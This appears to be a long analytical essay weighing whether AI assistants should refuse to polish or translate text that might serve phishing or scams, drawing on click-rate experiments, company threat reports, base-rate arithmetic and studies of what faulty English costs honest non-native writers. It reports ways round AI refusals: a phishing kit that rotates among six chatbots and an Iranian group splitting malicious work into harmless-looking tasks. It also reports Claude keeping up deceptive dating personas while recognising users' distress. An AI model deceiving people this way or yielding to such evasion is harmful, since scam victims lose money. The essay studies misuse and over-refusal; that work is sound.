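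Some employees received one of two generic emails. A person wrote one, which asked the reader to change a password. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the other, which invited the reader to fill in a staff survey. Other employees each received an email that a model had written for them alone, using what a web search for their address turned up. For a further 100 people, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same work by hand, with five minutes for reading and two for writing each email.

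| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give a click rate of 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, because they calculate that figure from the 3,310 emails sent. All the rates in the table are calculated from emails delivered. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%.

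The AI's generic email did slightly worse than the human one, which suggests that fluent AI prose is not enough on its own to make people click. With these numbers, though, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.9 points in the AI email's favour to 1.6 points against it.

But the human-written email was probably fluent too. The paper prints it in English translation, as a brief notice with a deadline and a link. The translation has no visible mistakes, though the translator may have corrected some that were in the original. But the text was based on a template from the university's own security training, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone added errors. The two emails also covered different topics, and some employees may have recognised the password notice from earlier exercises. The comparison therefore can't show what effect correcting an email full of errors would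 have.

Adding personal detail with AI clearly raised the click rate, by a factor of about 1.8 among people with information online. Czybik and colleagues report a larger effect, 2.74 times as many clicks as generic phishing, but every personalised email went to somebody with information online, while most of the generic emails went to people for whom the search found nothing. The lower figure compares the personalised emails with generic ones sent to 600 people who did have information online. Of the 547 generic emails that reached this group, 32 (5.9%) led to a click.

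The AI's emails drew clicks from 6.3% of the people with the most information online, compared with more than 12% of those with less. The researchers found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and strayed from the specific facts. The human expert did much better with the same sources, though with only 99 emails delivered, the expert's true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. The models were small enough for anybody to download, and a stronger model might have come closer to the expert.

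Stronger models have come closer to matching people in other experiments. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) found that 30–44% of people clicked on emails by GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, compared with 69–79% for emails that people had designed using psychological techniques and 19–28% for control emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), which had 101 participants, AI working alone and human experts each achieved a click rate of 54%, compared with 56% for AI with human help and 12% for control emails.

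The gap between 12% and 54% doesn't isolate the effect of good writing, because the AI and the experts both wrote spear phishing emails, which are tailored to particular people. Their emails therefore differed from the control emails in content as well as style. Comparing AI with experts doesn't show the effect of correct grammar either, because both write correctly. The same limitation applies to *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which found AI emails at least as effective as those by communications professionals at a large educational organisation.

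A much smaller experiment at Brigham Young University in Utah attracted press attention in 2026. Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, gave 25 volunteers twelve printed text messages each, six written by GPT-4 and six by students, all based on personal information the volunteers had supplied. The volunteers ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would have clicked on the link. They said they would click on 28.0% of the AI messages (42 of 150) and 21.3% of the students' (32 of 150). The difference was not statistically significant.

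The BYU preprint estimated an 80% probability that AI messages have any advantage over those written by people, however small. By the same method, the probability that AI raises the odds of a click by more than half is only 20%. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* misstated the 80% figure, reporting that AI matched or outperformed people "in 80% of cases". According to Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*, which covers the journal version published in 2026, the researchers would have needed about 100 participants to detect a difference of the size they saw.

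The subject of the text message mattered more than its author. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19% about hobbies and 17% about something they had posted online. Bad writing is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had already removed student messages of obviously low quality.

According to Paubox, some volunteers said in interviews that they took perfect grammar as a sign that a machine had written a message, and typos as proof that a person had. For them, a mistake might make a message more believable. These remarks came from a few people who were trying to guess which messages came from AI, not to detect fraud, but if the habit spreads, scammers will have less reason to correct their mistakes.

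*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* attributes the advantage of its AI-written emails over ordinary phishing mainly to personal information from social media, not to fluency alone. It compared them with thousands of real phishing emails and found that 75–92% of the AI-written emails counted as personalised, but only 8.6% of the real ones did.

### An experiment on mistakes alone

None of these experiments compared clicks on the same email with and without its mistakes. The closest is a study by NIST and Walmart. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. About 7% clicked and 17% reported the email. In the preliminary results of a follow-up survey, the type of cue made no difference to clicking.

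If that result holds, a spelling mistake may protect people about as well as an odd link or a suspicious offer, though possibly none of the cues protects them much. Jacobs and colleagues have not published a separate figure for spelling and grammar. Comparing types of cue also doesn't show what happens when a scammer removes one.

A small effect would be hard to find even in a large experiment. If correcting an email raised its click rate from 4% to 5%, researchers would need about 6,700 recipients for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Czybik and colleagues delivered fewer than 2,000 of each generic email. If Walmart's 50,000 employees were divided evenly among 26 cues, there would be about 1,900 for each cue.

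An effect that small could still matter in a large campaign, where one extra click per hundred emails means 10,000 extra clicks per million. For an impostor who writes only to Mr Harris, it raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The evidence on personal detail makes it likely that a scam's content matters more than its grammar, but it doesn't show how large the effect of grammar is.

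### Languages that scammers wrote badly

Translation could help a scammer more than polishing his English. He can already write to English readers in poor English, but if he knows no German, he needs a translator to write to Germans. Translation would thus give him a new country of possible victims, and the survey of Germans and South Koreans suggests that people seldom inspect email in their own language closely.

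Evidence that scammers have taken this opportunity is thin, partly because researchers have looked mostly at English-speaking countries. Most of the recipients in Barracuda's data lived where English is widely spoken, and Americans made up about 88% of the targets in Microsoft's invoice campaign. The German experiment does show that the writing is feasible. The AI chose between English and the local language for each personalised email, and even small, freely available models produced messages that people clicked on. But Czybik and colleagues don't give click rates by language, so we can't tell how much using the local language contributed.

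Language is only one barrier to a scammer entering a foreign market. To collect money from a German company, he may need a German bank account, invoices that look right to a German bookkeeper, and a way to answer when the bookkeeper calls. If she replies by email, an AI assistant can translate the messages in both directions, but the scammer still has to decide what to say.

AI may soon hold a scammer's conversations for him instead of only correcting his messages, which would save him the work of writing them. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment on "pig butchering", a romance scam by text message that ends in a fake cryptocurrency investment. The experiment, by researchers from universities in India, Italy, Australia and Israel, suggests that AI can replace the human scammer and may carry out most of the deception better than a person.

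### Getting the same edit elsewhere

However much a correction would help an impostor, refusing to make it prevents harm only if he then goes without it. He may instead get the same edit elsewhere, which is called substitution, and many other tools and people can polish text.

An old-fashioned spellchecker would not help the scammer much, because "details" and "is" are both real words. It would also have missed "we advice you" in the scam emails of 2009. Modern grammar checkers catch both errors. He could write the message in his own language and put it through a translation program, or try another chatbot. He could also pay someone to correct it, as French-speaking criminals once did when they advertised for editors.

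He could also use an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware without going through a company's chatbot. The open models in the German experiment wrote complete phishing emails, a harder job than correcting five sentences about a bank account. The writing step took about ten seconds per email and cost about half a cent, on hardware that rents for roughly $2 an hour.

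Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports on a $6,000 phishing kit that connects to six AI chatbots. If a buyer's request fails with one, they can try the other five.

The argument against refusing to correct grammar is that it makes the assistant's developer look careful but protects nobody. A refusal delays the impostor by a few minutes, and Mr Harris still receives the same fluent email. The only people who go without help are honest writers who take the refusal at face value.

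Defenders of refusal reply that even small obstacles stop some people. They can point out that free spellcheckers and translation programs existed in 2009, when most of the scam emails Blythe and colleagues examined still contained obvious mistakes. Some of these scammers may not have known their English was bad, or may have been too lazy to fix it, and people like that might also give up after a refusal.

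But scammers may also have left the mistakes in because the mistakes lost them few victims. If so, correcting the English adds little to the scam, and refusing to correct it prevents little fraud. A refusal would also affect only the scammers who ask for corrections, not those who never bothered. Scammers who ask already know their English is faulty and have decided to fix it, so they are more likely than the average scammer to try a second tool.

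Business email compromise costs victims about $123,000 per complaint on average, and few people would give up a chance at that sum because an AI tool's refusal delayed them by five minutes. A romance scammer who needs help with hundreds of messages has to find a more permissive tool only once. Delay seems most likely to deter beginners and people acting on impulse. There seems to be no direct evidence of how many scammers give up after a refusal.

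Even a guess can show what the disagreement is about. In the earlier example, correcting the message won impostors 8 extra payments per 100 bookkeepers. Suppose that 95 of every 100 refused impostors get the edit elsewhere. Refusing all 100 then prevents

5% × 8 = 0.4 payments

At $123,000 per loss, refusing 100 impostors prevents about $49,000 in losses, or $490 per impostor. If 99.5% find a substitute, the saving falls to $49 per impostor. Because the losses are so large, a refusal can save money on average even if it is very unlikely to stop any particular impostor. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many honest writers the assistant turns away for each impostor.

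If every company relies on the substitution argument and helps because the others would, that shared reasoning is part of why the edit is available everywhere. If the large companies all refused together, scammers would lose the most convenient sources of help. This would achieve little for grammar, since a small open model can correct "the details is" as well as a large commercial one can.

Joint refusal could do more against the parts of a scam where the best models have an advantage. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT compiled better profiles of people than their open models did. They had chosen open models partly because they assumed an attacker would not want to send his plans to a company's servers. An impostor forced to use an open model would therefore get somewhat worse research on Mr Harris, but almost equally good corrections to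 his verbs.

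## Why honest writers and scammers are hard to tell apart

Refusing to help scammers would be easy to defend if an AI assistant could do it without also refusing honest writers. It would need to find something in the draft or conversation that is common in fraudulent requests and rare in honest ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, have described many of the scammers they caught, and much of what those scammers typed could have come from an honest writer.

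### Who asks for editing

Chatterji and colleagues classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that 10.6% of messages were requests to edit or critique text the user supplied, and another 4.5% were requests for translation. At the 2.5 billion messages a day given in the United Nations University's summary, that is about 265 million editing messages and 110 million translation messages. The number of separate letters and emails is smaller, since one letter can take several messages.

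Many of these users are office workers. Among people in management and business, 52% of work-related ChatGPT messages concern writing, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports that adults under 26 send nearly half of all messages. Adoption is growing faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones.

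None of these figures measures how many people were writing in a second language. Many of the new users in poorer countries probably need English for work and didn't grow up with it, but others use ChatGPT only in their own language.

### What scammers ask for

The companies' threat reports give an unusually direct view of what scammers want from an assistant, but they cover only the scammers the companies caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also says it describes the most notable cases, not typical ones.

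Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram messaging app bot that wrote dating messages for romance scammers. It had more than 10,000 monthly users and could write for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies. Anthropic concluded that the bot let non-native speakers write persuasive messages without the usual linguistic red flags. In one screenshot, a user asks the bot to compliment a potential victim, a request that someone with a real dating profile might also make.

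Anthropic also found North Koreans who had taken remote jobs at technology companies under false identities to earn money for their government's weapons programmes. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having the job. They used it to write code and professional emails, and to explain workplace customs. Anthropic's simulated examples, written in faulty English, include a request for help with a "letter of intrest for this goverment position" and a question about what somebody meant by a message about the season's first picnic. Plenty of honest immigrants need the same help in their first office job abroad. The employers did receive work for their money. The workers lied about who they were and where their salaries went, and an email about a software bug would normally mention neither.

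Translation comes up often in OpenAI's cases. *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts that translated short comments between Urdu and English. The comments fitted a scam in which victims must pay before collecting wages from a job that doesn't exist. Later that year, *Scam operations* (2025) reported that most scammers' interactions with ChatGPT involved fairly simple tasks like translation. The scammers had mostly fitted AI into methods they already used.

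OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scam networks that very likely operated from Cambodia. One ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. The other posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. It most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets, sometimes asking for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. OpenAI writes that scammers in several cases used ChatGPT to produce messages that might be "less obviously non-native" than those in traditional scams.

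Some scammers ask for text that looks less polished. One of the simulated North Korean prompts specifies simple English words and no "AI terms". Scammers in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. But honest job applicants also worry about sounding like a machine, so this request doesn't distinguish scammers from honest writers either.

A large scam operation may not need to type requests into a chatbot. DVB (2026), a Burmese news organisation, reported on an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline* into scam software that developers had built using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The software lets scammers work in dozens of languages, and buyers of such tools took in tens of millions of dollars.

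### Senders who are victims too

Many people who send scam messages do so under duress. According to Fortune (2025), hundreds of thousands of people are forced to work on scams. Many live in huge compounds in Southeast Asia and send messages for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Graphic Online's *ChatGPT was used ‘to help scammers do their thing’* tells the story of Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan who accepted what a recruitment agency told him was a customer service job in Bangkok. He says he was abducted at the airport and spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, where he saw criminals use AI for fraud.

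*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, and translation by language models is one of the practices it describes. A Malaysian trafficking victim recalled that the boss bought phone numbers and identities in bulk. The workers used them to register social media accounts and then messaged strangers to add them as "clients".

Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic hand-offs. For example, at a fake dating agency that OpenAI reported on, a flirtatious "receptionist" chatted with each man and then passed him to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of "missions". A worker who only plays the receptionist may never ask for money, so his drafts may contain nothing worse than flirting.

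OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) found signs of forced labour in a network that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and created advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, accommodation and visas. These advertisements resemble honest recruitment for work abroad, but their intended victims are the people who will later have to send the scam messages.

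Judging requests by the sender's intent is awkward in these cases. A worker in a compound may want only to get home, but the person who believes his message still loses the money. The worker may also need the assistant's help for himself. Some of the Poipet conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and the criminal charges that trafficked workers might face. If a worker wrote to his embassy, the letter could contain the same mistakes as his investment pitch and come from the same account.

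### What bad grammar tells the assistant

Mistakes gave Mr Harris a modest warning, but the assistant receives a different selection of messages. People ask for corrections because they know or suspect that their English is faulty, whatever the message is for, so most of the drafts contain mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the fraudulent drafts and 85% of the honest ones do:

likelihood ratio = 90% ÷ 85% ≈ 1.06

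In the earlier example of Mr Harris's inbox, the ratio was 4, but here the assistant can learn almost nothing about who sent a draft from a mistake in it. If it refused every faulty draft, it would turn away most of the people who need corrections and still help any scammer who writes well and only wants a different tone.

The ratio could even be below 1, because a scammer who copies most of his text from a real bank's emails starts with better English than a workshop owner who writes her own.

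When someone asks for a translation, the assistant has no faulty English to judge, and the choice of languages doesn't help it identify scammers. Scammers in Cambodia translated between Urdu and English, but so do a great many honest people, and a rule that treated those languages as suspicious would mostly flag families, students and shopkeepers.

Bad grammar is useful evidence of fraud when it doesn't fit who the writer claims to be, as in a garbled official notice supposedly from a large bank.

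### Content evidence and honest look-alikes

A message's content distinguishes scammers from honest writers better than its grammar does, but each of the usual signs of a scam also appears in honest messages. The table lists six of these signs. Its phishing example comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and the other scams are described above.

| Content evidence | A scam that contained it | An honest message that shares it |
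|---|---|---|
| The claimed identity conflicts with the conversation | A simulated North Korean user lists a Manchester degree and asks whether Manchester has computer science | A secretary writes in her director's name |
| A request for passwords or other credentials | Korean-language operators drafted emails that posed as financial companies, and worked on convincing login pages | An IT department tells staff to reset their passwords |
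| Secrecy | The Poipet network told targets to keep their conversations secret | A woman invites friends to her husband's surprise party |
| One script for many names | The fake law firms used the same "attorneys" at several firms | A charity sends one appeal to all its donors |
| A payment that releases other money | The Poipet network asked for deposits to unlock rewards | A landlord asks for a deposit, to be returned later |
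| Guaranteed profits | The Poipet network promised "risk-free" investments | A bank advertises a fixed-rate savings account |

Looking more closely at a warning sign can help separate some honest messages from scams. Secrecy is most suspicious when it keeps the reader away from people who could check the story. The fake law firms drew up confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help, whereas a request to hide a surprise party from someone's husband leaves the reader free to check with others.

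Businesses often write to many recipients, but it is much less common for one user to write as many senders. A scam operation in Cambodia invited Americans to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen people, an expert and investors with varying degrees of confidence, seemed to be discussing investments. The scammers had written all the parts and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one request, which in this case revealed a good deal. A novelist might also submit a conversation among six investors, but it probably wouldn't include an invitation to join a trading platform.

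Honest businesses often ask for deposits too, but few make people pay before receiving money that supposedly already belongs to them. The fake law firms did this, demanding a 15% "service fee" before they would hand over funds they claimed to have recovered.

A mismatch between who a writer claims to be and how they write can be harder to interpret. OpenAI's 2026 report describes accounts that wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, though their users typed instructions in the simplified Chinese characters typical of mainland China. The emails were suspected social engineering aimed at Americans, not a scam for money. The mismatch helped OpenAI conclude that the users were in mainland China, but it would be weak evidence alone because many people who grew up on the mainland work in Hong Kong.

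People who receive suspicious messages also paste them into ChatGPT to ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that this happened up to three times as often as people used ChatGPT for scams. A message that urges secrecy, sets a deadline and guarantees profits may therefore be more likely to have been pasted in by a potential victim than by a scammer. The user's instruction usually shows which of the two is asking, because someone checking whether an email is real has no reason to have its grammar corrected. But a scammer or a potential victim could ask for the email to be translated.

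The companies' threat reports don't give how often honest requests contain these signs, so the signs' likelihood ratios are unknown. Promises of guaranteed profits and requests for payment to release money are probably strong evidence of fraud. Urgency is probably weak evidence, because it is common in invoices. The message about the workshop's new bank account contains none of the six signs in the table, whether the workshop or a scammer sent it.

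### A fraud that no single conversation revealed

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a fraud that a check for bad grammar would have missed. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had a quota for matching and messaging, which they refilled with coins bought in the app.

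The studio also recruited real people, mainly to make the apps seem authentic. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. A smaller AI model suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one.

Claude had access only to the conversation and the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins. According to Anthropic, this system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Its instructions were never to reveal that the personas were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A character in an honest companion app might have similar instructions, but its user would know that the character was a machine. The dating apps were fraudulent because their users didn't know this. The advertising that had misled them did not appear in the conversation.

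Anthropic says that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange, but a few conversations did contain clues. In a small number of the sampled cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

The studio wanted whole conversations, far more than polishing, but the assistant lacked the same kind of fact that it lacks with the workshop's message. It couldn't know what the dating-app users believed, and it can't know who owns the new bank account.

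A scammer can also hide the important facts by splitting up the work. Anthropic's report describes an Iranian group that built phishing tools by dividing the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent against the smaller tasks. A scammer could get a fraudulent letter corrected the same way, with less effort, by submitting the greeting and the bank details in separate conversations.

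The companies have more evidence than a single conversation. The dating network used thousands of personas, bought access to Claude through resellers, and built its apps to hide their payment system during app store review. OpenAI places translation in a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. It says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated interactions.

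Even investigators who can search across accounts often need a tip. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Poipet network, an independent researcher led Anthropic to the Telegram bot, and public reporting helped Anthropic find the North Korean accounts. An assistant that has to answer one request within seconds has neither these tips nor data from other accounts.

### Why most refusals would hit honest writers

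Even a good rule for spotting scammers will refuse mostly honest people if scammers are rare enough. Here is an example with invented figures. An assistant receives 1,000,000 editing requests, each from a different person, and 500 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.05%. The company adopts a rule that stops 60% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the honest ones:

- fraudulent: 500 × 60% = 300 refused
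- honest: 999,500 × 2% = 19,990 refused

The rule stops 300 scammers and lets the other 200 get their edit. It also refuses 19,990 honest writers, about 67 for every scammer it stops, so about 1.5% of its 20,290 refusals are correct.

The rule in this example is quite good, with a likelihood ratio of 60% ÷ 2% = 30, compared with 4 for bad grammar in Mr Harris's inbox. It still performs badly because there are 1,999 honest requests for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among honest writers produces many mistakes. The next table applies the same rule at four base rates.

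| Fraudulent requests per million | Scammers refused | Honest writers refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 19,999 | 0.15% |
| 500 | 300 | 19,990 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 19,900 | 13% |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 19,000 | 61% |

The number of honest people refused hardly changes from row to row. Correct refusals would outnumber mistaken ones only if more than one request in 31 were fraudulent or if the rule were more accurate. At 500 fraudulent requests per million, the rule would have to refuse fewer than 0.03% of honest writers, instead of 2%, while still stopping 60% of the scammers.

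OpenAI's figures allow a rough guess at the real base rate. In 2025, people used ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month", and up to three times as often as others used it for scams. If "millions" means six million, scammers used it at least two million times a month. ChatGPT received about 75 billion messages a month, and about 11 billion of them asked for editing or translation. If each scam use were a single message of this kind, the base rate would be

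2 million ÷ 11.3 billion ≈ 0.02%

With ten messages per use, the rate would be about 0.2%, so the 0.05% in the example is at least plausible. The guess could be badly wrong. OpenAI can't count scammers it doesn't recognise, which would make the true rate higher, but many scam uses had nothing to do with editing, which would make it lower.

The base rate also depends on what the message is about. Birthday invitations and university essays are among the million requests, and few of them can be part of a payment fraud. Suppose that 20,000 of the requests are for messages that direct a payment to a new bank account, and that 200 of the 500 fraudulent requests are among them. The base rate in this group is 1%, which is 20 times the overall rate. If the company applied its rule only here, and the rule worked equally well, the result would be:

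- fraudulent: 200 × 60% = 120 refused
- honest: 19,800 × 2% = 396 refused

About 23% of these refusals are correct, compared with 1.5% before, and the number of honest people refused falls from 19,990 to 396. But the rule misses the 300 fraudulent requests outside the group, and it would probably stop fewer than 60% of the impostors inside it, because a short notice of a new account needs no secrecy, passwords or promises of profit. The 396 honest people refused would be people like the workshop's owner, who really have changed banks and need to tell their customers.

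## What refusal costs honest non-native writers

If an assistant refuses to correct the message about the new bank account, the workshop's owner still has to tell Mr Harris where to send the money. She may get the edit elsewhere and lose only a few minutes. If she gives up and sends her own draft, the false refusal leaves her with whatever disadvantage faulty English brings an honest writer. Researchers have measured that disadvantage in hiring, renting and scientific publishing.

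### What faulty prose costs its writer

In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people with recent hiring experience in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to judge three invented résumés each. Each résumé contained zero, two or five spelling errors, such as "vollybal" for "volleybal". The recruiters rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that they would invite the applicant to an interview. Two errors lowered the rating by 0.73 points, roughly cancelling the benefit of voluntary work, and five lowered it by 1.85 points. The researchers interpreted these as falls of 7.3 and 18.5 percentage points in the chance of an interview, though the recruiters had no real jobs to fill and their ratings may not match whom they would actually invite.

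About half of the penalty came from what recruiters inferred about the applicant. They took spelling errors mainly as a sign of lower mental ability, and to a lesser extent of carelessness and poor interpersonal skills. These inferences are doubtful when the applicant is writing in a second language. The invented applicants were all native speakers of Dutch, so the experiment doesn't show whether recruiters would excuse a non-native writer's mistakes or judge them more harshly. In an American experiment that Sterkens and colleagues review, non-white applicants received lower salary offers than white applicants when both had errors in their profiles.

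An experiment on renting comes closer to the non-native case. For *Field Experiment Tests for Discrimination against Hispanics*, Hanson and Santas (2014) wrote to 3,072 American landlords who had advertised on Craigslist in early 2011. Each landlord received one enquiry under a typical white man's name and one under a Hispanic man's name. Some of the Hispanic names, like Alex Lopez, suggested someone at home in American culture, while others, like Ruben Ramirez Chacon, suggested a recent immigrant. Some emails were formal and correct, some were informal with ordinary mistakes, and some contained mistakes typical of Spanish speakers. The table shows how often landlords replied positively, for example by offering a viewing, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

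| Sender's name | Correct English | Ordinary mistakes | Spanish speakers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34.5% | 30.8% | not tested |
| Hispanic, assimilated | 30.9% | 30.7% | 32.4% |
| Hispanic, recent immigrant | 31.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |

Mistakes typical of Spanish speakers did not hurt men with names like Alex Lopez, but apparent immigrants who made them got about a quarter fewer positive replies. The landlords may have taken the mistakes as confirmation that the sender was new to the country and rejected him for that reason. Grammar may not explain the whole drop, since the correct emails were also more formal and Hanson and Santas designed the experiment to compare names, not texts. Still, apparent immigrants who wrote correct English did about as well as men with names like Alex Lopez, and a real immigrant can have his English corrected more easily than he can change his name.

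In science, imperfect English can get a paper rejected. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities and asked whether a journal had ever rejected one of their papers because of its English. Among scientists who had published only one paper in English, 14% of native speakers said yes, compared with 38% of those from countries with moderate English proficiency and 36% of those from countries with low proficiency. These are the scientists' own accounts, and editors may have had other reasons. But the survey left out everyone who had never published in English, and some of them may have been harmed most. According to *Science over language*, there is evidence that reviewers often think less of the science itself when a paper falls short of native fluency.

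None of these studies measured whether readers suspected fraud. The closest evidence is *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, which found that spelling errors make readers trust a short message less, and that each error adds to the penalty. Nobody seems to have counted how often recipients mistake an honest message for a scam because of its English, so the owner's risk of losing a payment this way is plausible but unmeasured.

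### What correction gains

A penalty for mistakes doesn't prove that correcting them helps, because people who write badly may differ in other ways that employers notice. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) addressed this problem in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, a field experiment that gave help at random. The fullest account is a working paper by van Inwegen (Wiles's earlier name), Munyikwa and Horton (2023).

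The experiment took place on a large online labour market in June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It included 480,948 people signing up to look for work. For half of them, the box where they described themselves underlined mistakes and suggested corrections. The other half had an ordinary box. Many people never finished signing up, so the main analysis covers the 194,700 whose profiles included some writing and were approved by the platform.

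In the following month, employers hired 3.09% of the people without the tool and 3.34% of those with it. That is an 8% increase (plausible range 3% to 13%), or about one extra hire for every 400 people with the tool. People with the tool did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the difference probably came from how employers reacted to their profiles.

The published article calls the tool "nongenerative". The tool suggested changes to the user's own words and did not write the profile, so its help was close to polishing, although it also advised on style and tone.

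Correction could raise hiring for two reasons. Clear writing may help an employer see what a worker can do. Or bad writing may be a sign of a bad worker, in which case the tool hides something the employer would want to know. Employers' average private ratings of the people they hired were almost identical, at 8.84 out of 10 with the tool and 8.835 without it. If the tool had hidden bad workers, ratings should have been lower with it.

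The ratings make it unlikely that the workers who owed their jobs to the tool were very bad, but these workers might have been slightly worse than the rest without anyone detecting it. They made up only about 7% of the people hired with the tool, so if each of them had scored a full point lower, the whole group's average would have dropped by about 0.07, which is the same size as the uncertainty in the comparison.

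The tool seems to have helped native and non-native writers about equally. Van Inwegen and colleagues had no record of people's first languages, so they treated anyone who logged in from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia as a native speaker. The tool improved spelling more for people in other countries, but it raised their chance of being hired only from 2.63% to 2.86%, a gain of 8.5%. In the four English-speaking countries, the chance rose from 5.14% to 5.52%, a gain of 7.4%. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that correction left non-native writers about as far behind as before.

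Some of the extra jobs might otherwise have gone to applicants without the tool, though the experiment did not measure this. If so, refusal does more harm to applicants who were already losing out because of their English, since they have to compete with others whose mistakes an assistant corrected.

### When good writing stops meaning anything

There is a serious argument that honest people lose when everybody can write well. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, another online labour market. Before language models spread, good workers tended to put more effort into tailoring their applications to the job. Employers valued this, and an application that was better tailored by one standard deviation helped a worker as much as asking for $26 less. Once models could write such applications in seconds, a well-tailored one no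 longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

The researchers then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. If correct English is likewise a sign of an honest supplier, polishing everyone's messages might make honest suppliers harder to recognise.

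The comparison is imperfect because fitting an application to a job is different from correcting its grammar. An application that addresses the employer's problem shows that the worker read and understood the advertisement. Correct verbs show that the writer knows English or had help. If the workshop's owner writes "the details is", Mr Harris learns almost nothing about her hinges from the mistake.

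*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the effects of an AI tool for writing cover letters that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. The tool helped weaker writers most in fitting their letters to the job. The link between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' past reviews. The researchers found no change in total hiring or wages, so the market did not suffer the losses in the simulation, at least in the first few months.

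Relying on past reviews may favour established workers over newcomers, and the same could happen among suppliers. The workshop has dealt with Mr Harris for years, but a foreign firm writing to him for the first time has only its email. If fluent English no longer reassures anyone, that firm may find it harder to win his trust. Refusing to correct its English would not help, because the other firms writing to him could still write in fluent English.

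### Automated suspicion in different languages

An assistant's developer might ask a language model to judge whether a draft looks like fraud. The model would make mistakes, and it might make more of them for some writers than for others. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 170 honest emails and 9 phishing emails in English, and then on the same emails in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The table gives how many honest emails each model wrongly labeled as phishing, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

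| Language | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 (2.4%) | 17 (10.0%) | 41 (24.1%) |
| Bangla | 52 (30.6%) | 22 (12.9%) | 75 (44.1%) |
| Chinese | 29 (17.1%) | 24 (14.1%) | 76 (44.7%) |
| Hindi | 42 (24.7%) | 24 (14.1%) | 70 (41.2%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate of the three on honest English emails, but it wrongly flagged thirteen times as many honest emails when they were in Bangla. That rise is very unlikely to be chance, even with only 170 emails, while GPT-4o's rise from 17 to 22 could easily be chance. In Bangla, Claude caught all 9 phishing emails, one more than in English, but it also wrongly flagged 48 more honest emails.

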